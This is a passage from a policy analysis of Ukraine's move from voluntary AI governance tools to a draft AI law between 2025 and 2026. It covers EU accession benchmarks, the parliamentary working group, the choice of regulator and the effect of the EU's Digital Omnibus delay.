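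By mid-2026 there were ten sectoral guides, including ones for lawyers and for human resources, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*. The ministry opened the draft, which covers the period to 2030, to public comment on 15 June 2026.

A guide can help a company that wants to behave well but does not know how. CEDEM added a workbook to one of its guides so that newsrooms can audit themselves, according to its annual report for 2025. But there are no figures on how many employers, schools or newsrooms have changed their practices because of a guide.

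The ministry wanted the tools to make future rules predictable, but the draft strategy reports that many small and medium-sized enterprises are still unsure what EU rules on AI will require of them. Most of these businesses probably never used the tools. Only 4.6% of Ukrainian enterprises reported using any AI in 2025, and even fewer develop it.

### Tools that stayed on paper

There is no sign that the ministry launched its labelling system. The draft strategy's list of key steps includes the sandbox, the code, HUDERIA and the guides, but not labelling or the legal advice platform. In a March 2026 review of Ukraine's approach, Kozhukhar and Petrenko described both tools by referring to the White Paper, and wrote that it "anticipates" the legal advice platform.

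The platform is probably the greater loss. The ministry designed it for the many companies that could not get into the sandbox, which received more than 80 applications in its first year and had taken 15 companies through testing. Some of the other applicants may still get a place. In the meantime they can use the guides, but they won't find answers there to questions about a particular product.

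The Responsible AI Centre is harder to classify. The ministry runs an AI website where citizens and companies can read news, an explanation of its approach and information about the sandbox. The White Paper also promised a single place to use the tools, but sandbox participants have accounts on the Ukrainian Startup Fund's portal, and companies that want to sign the code email the self-regulatory organisation's secretariat.

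### Agreements with large AI platforms

The ministry also wanted help from the companies behind the most popular AI models. Under its plan, two Ukrainian organisations, CEDEM and Digital Security Lab, would pass on users' complaints to these companies if they found a breach of the AI service's own terms of use. The plan borrowed the idea of "trusted flaggers" from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from approved organisations. The scheme needed the companies' consent because Ukraine had no law to compel them.

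The White Paper estimates that four agreements could cover about 84% of possible violations. That figure is the sum of four market shares (39%, 30%, 8% and 7%) from a 2023 chart by the research firm IoT Analytics.

The inference only works if every company causes violations in proportion to its market share. If the four large companies caused one violation for each percentage point of the market they held, and their smaller, less careful competitors caused ten, the large companies would account for 84 of 244 violations, or about a third.

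That calculation covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content. In the White Paper's list of the top AI products in Ukraine in January 2024, face recognition scored 34%, slightly more than ChatGPT's 33%. The market data are also global, so they may not match what Ukrainians use.

Even when a company is covered, the harm people suffer from its technology may not be. If the company in Lviv had built its hiring software on an OpenAI model, a rejected applicant might not know that software had scored her or whose model it used, and in that case she would have nothing to report. If she did complain, OpenAI could enforce its terms against the software company, but it could not reopen the retailer's hiring decision.

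No signed agreement with any of the four companies is publicly known. Almost two years after the White Paper, Kozhukhar and Petrenko still described the partnership as something the ministry "proposes". The draft strategy does not list the partnership among the steps taken, and the AI section of CEDEM's annual report mentions the code, training and guides but no work on complaints. The ministry has worked with Google on AI training for civil servants, which is useful but gives users no new way to complain.

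### Outside assessments

The most useful outside review is the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which covers developments up to June 2025. The OECD found that Ukraine had made significant progress but that many initiatives were still at a preliminary stage. Tools for monitoring AI, making it transparent and detecting skewed data were "nascent" and mostly non-binding, and the government had no central register of the AI systems it used. The OECD also found that the guidance for public servants dealt mainly with individual behaviour, and recommended standards for whole organisations. Because the review is about AI in government, it doesn't show how well the tools worked for companies, and it was too early to assess the sandbox.

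A later assessment under a UNESCO project covered the whole country. *Advancing AI Readiness for Resilient Growth in Ukraine* (2026), a summary by PMCG, the consultancy that carried it out, praises Ukraine's digital government and IT sector. Its list of critical gaps includes the lack of a comprehensive regulatory framework, weak coordination between institutions, and too little investment in innovation and skills. The assessment is not fully independent, because its team leader, Oleksii Molchanovskyi, chairs the expert committee behind the roadmap. If anything, his role makes the finding about regulation more striking, though the roadmap had always presented the voluntary tools as preparation for a law.

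Ukraine also rose 14 places in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights. It ranked 40th of 195 countries according to UNN's *Ukraine climbed 14 positions in the global artificial intelligence ranking*, or 41st according to the draft strategy. In its mock-up of the Responsible AI Centre, the ministry had imagined a ten-place rise in an index of responsible AI. The Oxford Insights index instead measures how ready governments are to use AI, so a country can rise in it without protecting anyone from biased hiring tools.

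## From voluntary tools to a draft law, 2025 to 2026

dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation is not in hurry*, apparently from December 2024, reported that the ministry would not start work on a bill until 2027, three years later than the roadmap had planned. Work actually started in June 2026, after the EU had made alignment with its AI rules a condition of membership.

### Help from the EU

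In July 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation began a partnership with the EU4Digital Facility, an EU programme that supports digital policy in neighbouring countries. According to the ministry's *AI regulation* (2025), the programme would give Ukraine the expertise to write the AI Act into national law and set up institutions for governing AI.

A series of workshops opened on 7 October with more than 150 participants. They came from parliament, several ministries, the Ombudsman's Office, the telecoms regulator, universities, business and civil society. The Ministry of Defence also took part, although the White Paper had ruled out national regulation of military AI.

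The ministry also gave new dates for the two stages. It would foster self-regulation until 2027 and bring EU standards on AI into Ukrainian legislation by 2030. Under the roadmap, the voluntary period would have ended by October 2026.

Meanwhile, Ukraine wanted to become a permanent observer on the European AI Board, which advises on how to apply the Act, and to join the Board's subgroups, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in June in *Ukraine asks to join EU AI policy coordinating body*. *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2025) reports that the Commission granted Ukraine observer status and that a team from the ministry attended its first high-level meeting on 24 October. The team described its plans for adopting the Act and said that Ukraine needed support with its sandbox and its regulatory institutions. At the same meeting, EU countries discussed the need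 to simplify their own rules.

The seat gives Ukrainian officials early notice of changes to a law they are supposed to copy. Moldova later received the same status, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*, so the seat does not show that Ukraine is ahead of other candidates.

### The strategy and the accession programme

The ministry wrote its draft AI strategy to 2030 with Estonian experts and presented it at a conference in Kyiv. The strategy covers government, education, healthcare, defence and business, according to ERR News' *Ukraine unveils national AI strategy developed with Estonian experts*. The ministry asked for feedback on a draft in March 2026, before the public consultation in June. The draft's action plan provides for recommendations on responsible military AI.

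The strategy is largely about using AI. The ministry wants Ukraine to be among the world's top three countries for AI in the public sector by 2030, according to SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). The commitment to a law comes from the accession talks.

In March 2026 the Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for every group of negotiating chapters. SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reports that on 1 April the government approved a national programme for adapting Ukrainian law to EU law, and that the programme provides for a separate law on AI.

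Taras Kachka, then deputy prime minister for European integration, told parliament's digital committee on 30 June that the chapter on digital policy has two benchmarks, according to the committee's transcript. Ukraine must bring its legislation into line with EU law in a list of fields that includes AI. It must also show that it has the administrative capacity to enforce that legislation, so a law without a working regulator would not be enough.

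The programme's target for AI is December 2028. Another official told the committee that Ukraine could write and pass a law earlier, but the date also allowed time to create an institution and hire and train its staff. Kachka thought it realistic to close the negotiations in 2028 and join the EU in 2030. If both dates held, the regulator would have little more than a year of practice before accession.

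### The working group

More than 100 people joined the working group on the bill, including members of parliament, officials, representatives of civil society organisations, and Ukrainian and foreign experts. At the first meeting, which SUD.UA reported on 13 June 2026, they discussed why Ukraine needed a law and the bill's concept and structure. They also heard about preparations for a regulator and for companies. The stated aim was a "balanced regulatory model" that protects people's rights and supports innovation, which is general enough to fit almost any AI law. It is not publicly known which parts of the AI Act the group wanted to copy first.

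SUD.UA reported that the parliamentary committee hosted the group's first meeting, while dev.ua reported that the ministry did. The ministry may have provided the room, but the committee's transcripts show that the group is parliament's. In June an official told the members that the group worked under their committee, and in August a ministry official said that the ministry was taking part in it.

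This could help the bill politically. Volodymyr Ariev, a committee member from the European Solidarity party, said in June that digital bills had passed without trouble when the committee and the ministry involved his party in the drafting. Members of parliament can also register a bill without waiting for the cabinet. But a group of more than 100 people may be slow to agree on a text.

### Who would enforce the law

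Officials were considering a single digital regulator based on the existing telecoms regulator, NKEK. It would also enforce rules on online platforms that follow the EU's Digital Services Act. The official who described the idea to the committee in June said AI could be added to its responsibilities if the working group and the government agreed. Kachka called the single regulator the government's position but said the EU did not require one. In his view, an EU act that requires an independent regulator does not necessarily require a new one.

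Ariev wanted to settle this question first. He feared that Ukraine would otherwise create several regulators and merge them later, and that the bureaucracy would grow in the process.

The ministry's wartime argument about cost was based on creating a new body. Building on NKEK would partly answer that argument, because NKEK already has offices, managers and legal powers. It would still need people who can examine a hiring model for bias, and regulating telecoms provides little practice in that.

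### After the change of government

Bornyakov was acting minister when the group began work. After a change of government in the summer, Oksana Ferchuk took over the ministry, and on 20 August she presented her plans to the committee. When Ariev asked whether she supported the work on the bill, she said her interest was "one hundred percent", according to the transcript.

Ferchuk was less enthusiastic about the EU law that Ukraine is supposed to copy. She said that the EU regulated AI very strictly, which did not speed up product development, and that Ukraine would look at the European experience "carefully". But she also said that Ukraine was obliged to draft the bill and would do so. The change of government therefore left the plan in place, though the minister may look for the least strict version the EU will accept.

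One of her officials said the group was going through the bill section by section because it was so large. The group wanted to produce a "conceptual document" that could move forward as soon as possible. This suggests it did not yet have a complete text in August.

As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that the group had published a bill or that anyone had registered one in parliament. A draft law "On Artificial Intelligence" appeared in May on the website constitutionalist.com.ua, but nothing connects it to the working group. The draft's opening resembles the first article of the AI Act but adds the competitiveness of the national economy to the aims. The draft covers AI systems and general-purpose models.

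The timetable has changed several times since the roadmap:

| Date of plan | Source | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Roadmap | Start drafting in 2024 |
| Apparently December 2024 | Ministry, reported by dev.ua | Start drafting in 2027 |
| October 2025 | Ministry | Self-regulation until 2027, EU standards in legislation by 2030 |
| April 2026 | Adaptation programme | AI law and institution by December 2028 |
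| June 2026 | Ministry, reported by dev.ua | Develop the law during 2026 |

Drafting began about two years later than planned in the roadmap, but earlier than the ministry had expected at the end of 2024. Neither of the partial drafts that the roadmap seems to schedule for 2024 and 2026 had appeared by early December 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While Ukraine was starting to draft its law, the EU amended the law Ukraine was using as a model. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to uses such as hiring and education, and the second to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The Ukrainian business newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda reported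 the delay under the headline "Something went wrong".

Other parts of the Act stayed in force, including the first bans and the duties for providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Transparency duties began to apply in August 2026. The hypothetical company in Lviv would therefore have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements for its hiring software. But if it sold a German client a chatbot that interviews applicants, the applicants would already have to be told they were talking to a machine.

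The amendment also banned apps that generate fake nude images of people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kachka had told the committee in June that the EU's deregulation efforts would probably replace some rules with others. The ban fits that prediction, although the postponement did give companies relief.

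### Whether the delay supports waiting

In January 2026 a research fellow at IER, a Ukrainian economic think tank, argued in European Pravda that the delay was an opportunity. He wrote that Ukraine would have to align with the AI Act sooner or later and could now prepare "without haste or excessive pressure on business". He warned that introducing strict rules too early could stifle a growing industry, while ignoring European standards would cut companies off from the EU market.

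The EU's delay supports waiting on the high-risk duties. If Ukraine had copied the original text and dates, its companies could have faced these duties in August 2026, sixteen months before their competitors in the EU. Parliament would then have had to amend a law it had just passed. But the ministry had waited for other reasons, mainly the cost of a regulator and the novelty of AI, so avoiding this problem was partly luck.

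The delay is a much weaker argument for postponing bans or transparency rules, which the EU did not put off. Ukraine could pass these first and set a later date for the high-risk duties.

The changes also make the Act harder to copy. Viktoriia Podhorna, another member of the digital committee, warned at the June meeting that AI was developing so quickly that a law prepared for 2028 could be out of date by then. She said an expert who had worked on the AI Act expected the EU to revise it every two years, and she proposed that Ukraine update its law at the same time. Ukraine can easily adopt new dates, but new bans and duties are harder to adopt because they may require new powers for the regulator and more explanation for companies.

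Finishing a bill soon would also keep Ukraine from learning from how the EU enforces its rules on hiring software. If Ukraine keeps to December 2028, it can watch that enforcement for a year before its own law is due.

### Kostenko's case against copying

Oleksii Kostenko, who heads a laboratory on immersive technologies and law at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, made a broader objection in July 2026. According to the weekly ZN.UA, he considered a mechanical transfer of the AI Act into Ukrainian law a dead end.

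Kostenko based his argument on Europe's dependence on American technology, citing Mario Draghi's report on the EU's competitiveness. The report found that about 70% of foundation models (large models that other products build on) came from the United States and that American companies controlled more than 65% of Europe's cloud market. Kostenko concluded that rules alone do not give a country control over its technology. If Ukraine copied Europe's rules without building its own data centres, servers and models, he argued, it would take on Europe's restrictions without gaining its capabilities and would still depend on American or Chinese technology. He wanted Ukraine to write its own AI laws and a Digital Code covering data, algorithms, digital identity, virtual assets and robots.

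The figures show that regulation does not create an AI industry, but they are not evidence that the AI Act held one back. Draghi published his report in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force and before any of its duties applied. American companies had built their lead in cloud computing long before then. The figures also suggest that European capabilities are fairly limited, so Ukraine would miss out on less than the slogan implies.

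Ukraine is borrowing technology as well as rules. Ferchuk told the committee in August that equipment for the state's "AI factory" had arrived and that a national language model, developed with the telecoms company Kyivstar, should be publicly available in January 2027. These projects do not remove the dependence that worries Kostenko. The state is building the AI factory with the American chipmaker Nvidia, and in August an official said that the government's school app, Mriia, was using Google's AI.

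On 6 August the business news site Status reported another objection, from an expert who said European AI laws do not suit Ukraine because they were designed for peacetime. The Act exempts defence uses, so this matters less for weapons than for products with both civilian and military uses, which Ukrainian companies have good reason to make.

### The ministry's answer

In June, before Kostenko's article appeared, the ministry had argued that the law would synchronise Ukraine's rules with the EU's and allow developers to "confidently enter international markets", dev.ua reported. It said that companies had first had room to innovate and received help preparing for the new rules, and were now ready for legislation. Roman Kyslyi, the new head of the ministry's AI centre, also put development first. The news outlet 24 Kanal said in introducing its interview with him that month that he explained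 why Ukraine could not risk being cautious in developing AI.

The market argument is weaker than the accession argument, because companies that sell in the EU must follow the AI Act anyway. A matching Ukrainian law would mainly spare them a second set of rules at home.

EU accession leaves Ukraine less choice. Kira Rudyk, a committee member who wanted a Ukrainian law without the Act's restrictions, asked Kachka in June whether the Commission now accepted that the Act went too far. Kachka replied that he had no clear signal of this and that Ukraine had to comply with EU rules as fully as possible, without waiting for the EU to change them. Ukraine has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but EU officials said in 2024 that the treaty was no substitute for the Act.

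Kachka said Ukraine could still have its own model as long as it fitted the EU's rules, which he compared to a socket. Any differences from the AI Act may not last long, because the Act will apply directly once Ukraine joins the EU. If Ukraine passes its law in 2028 and joins in 2030, they would last about two years. Kostenko's Digital Code could last longer where it covers matters that EU law leaves to member states.
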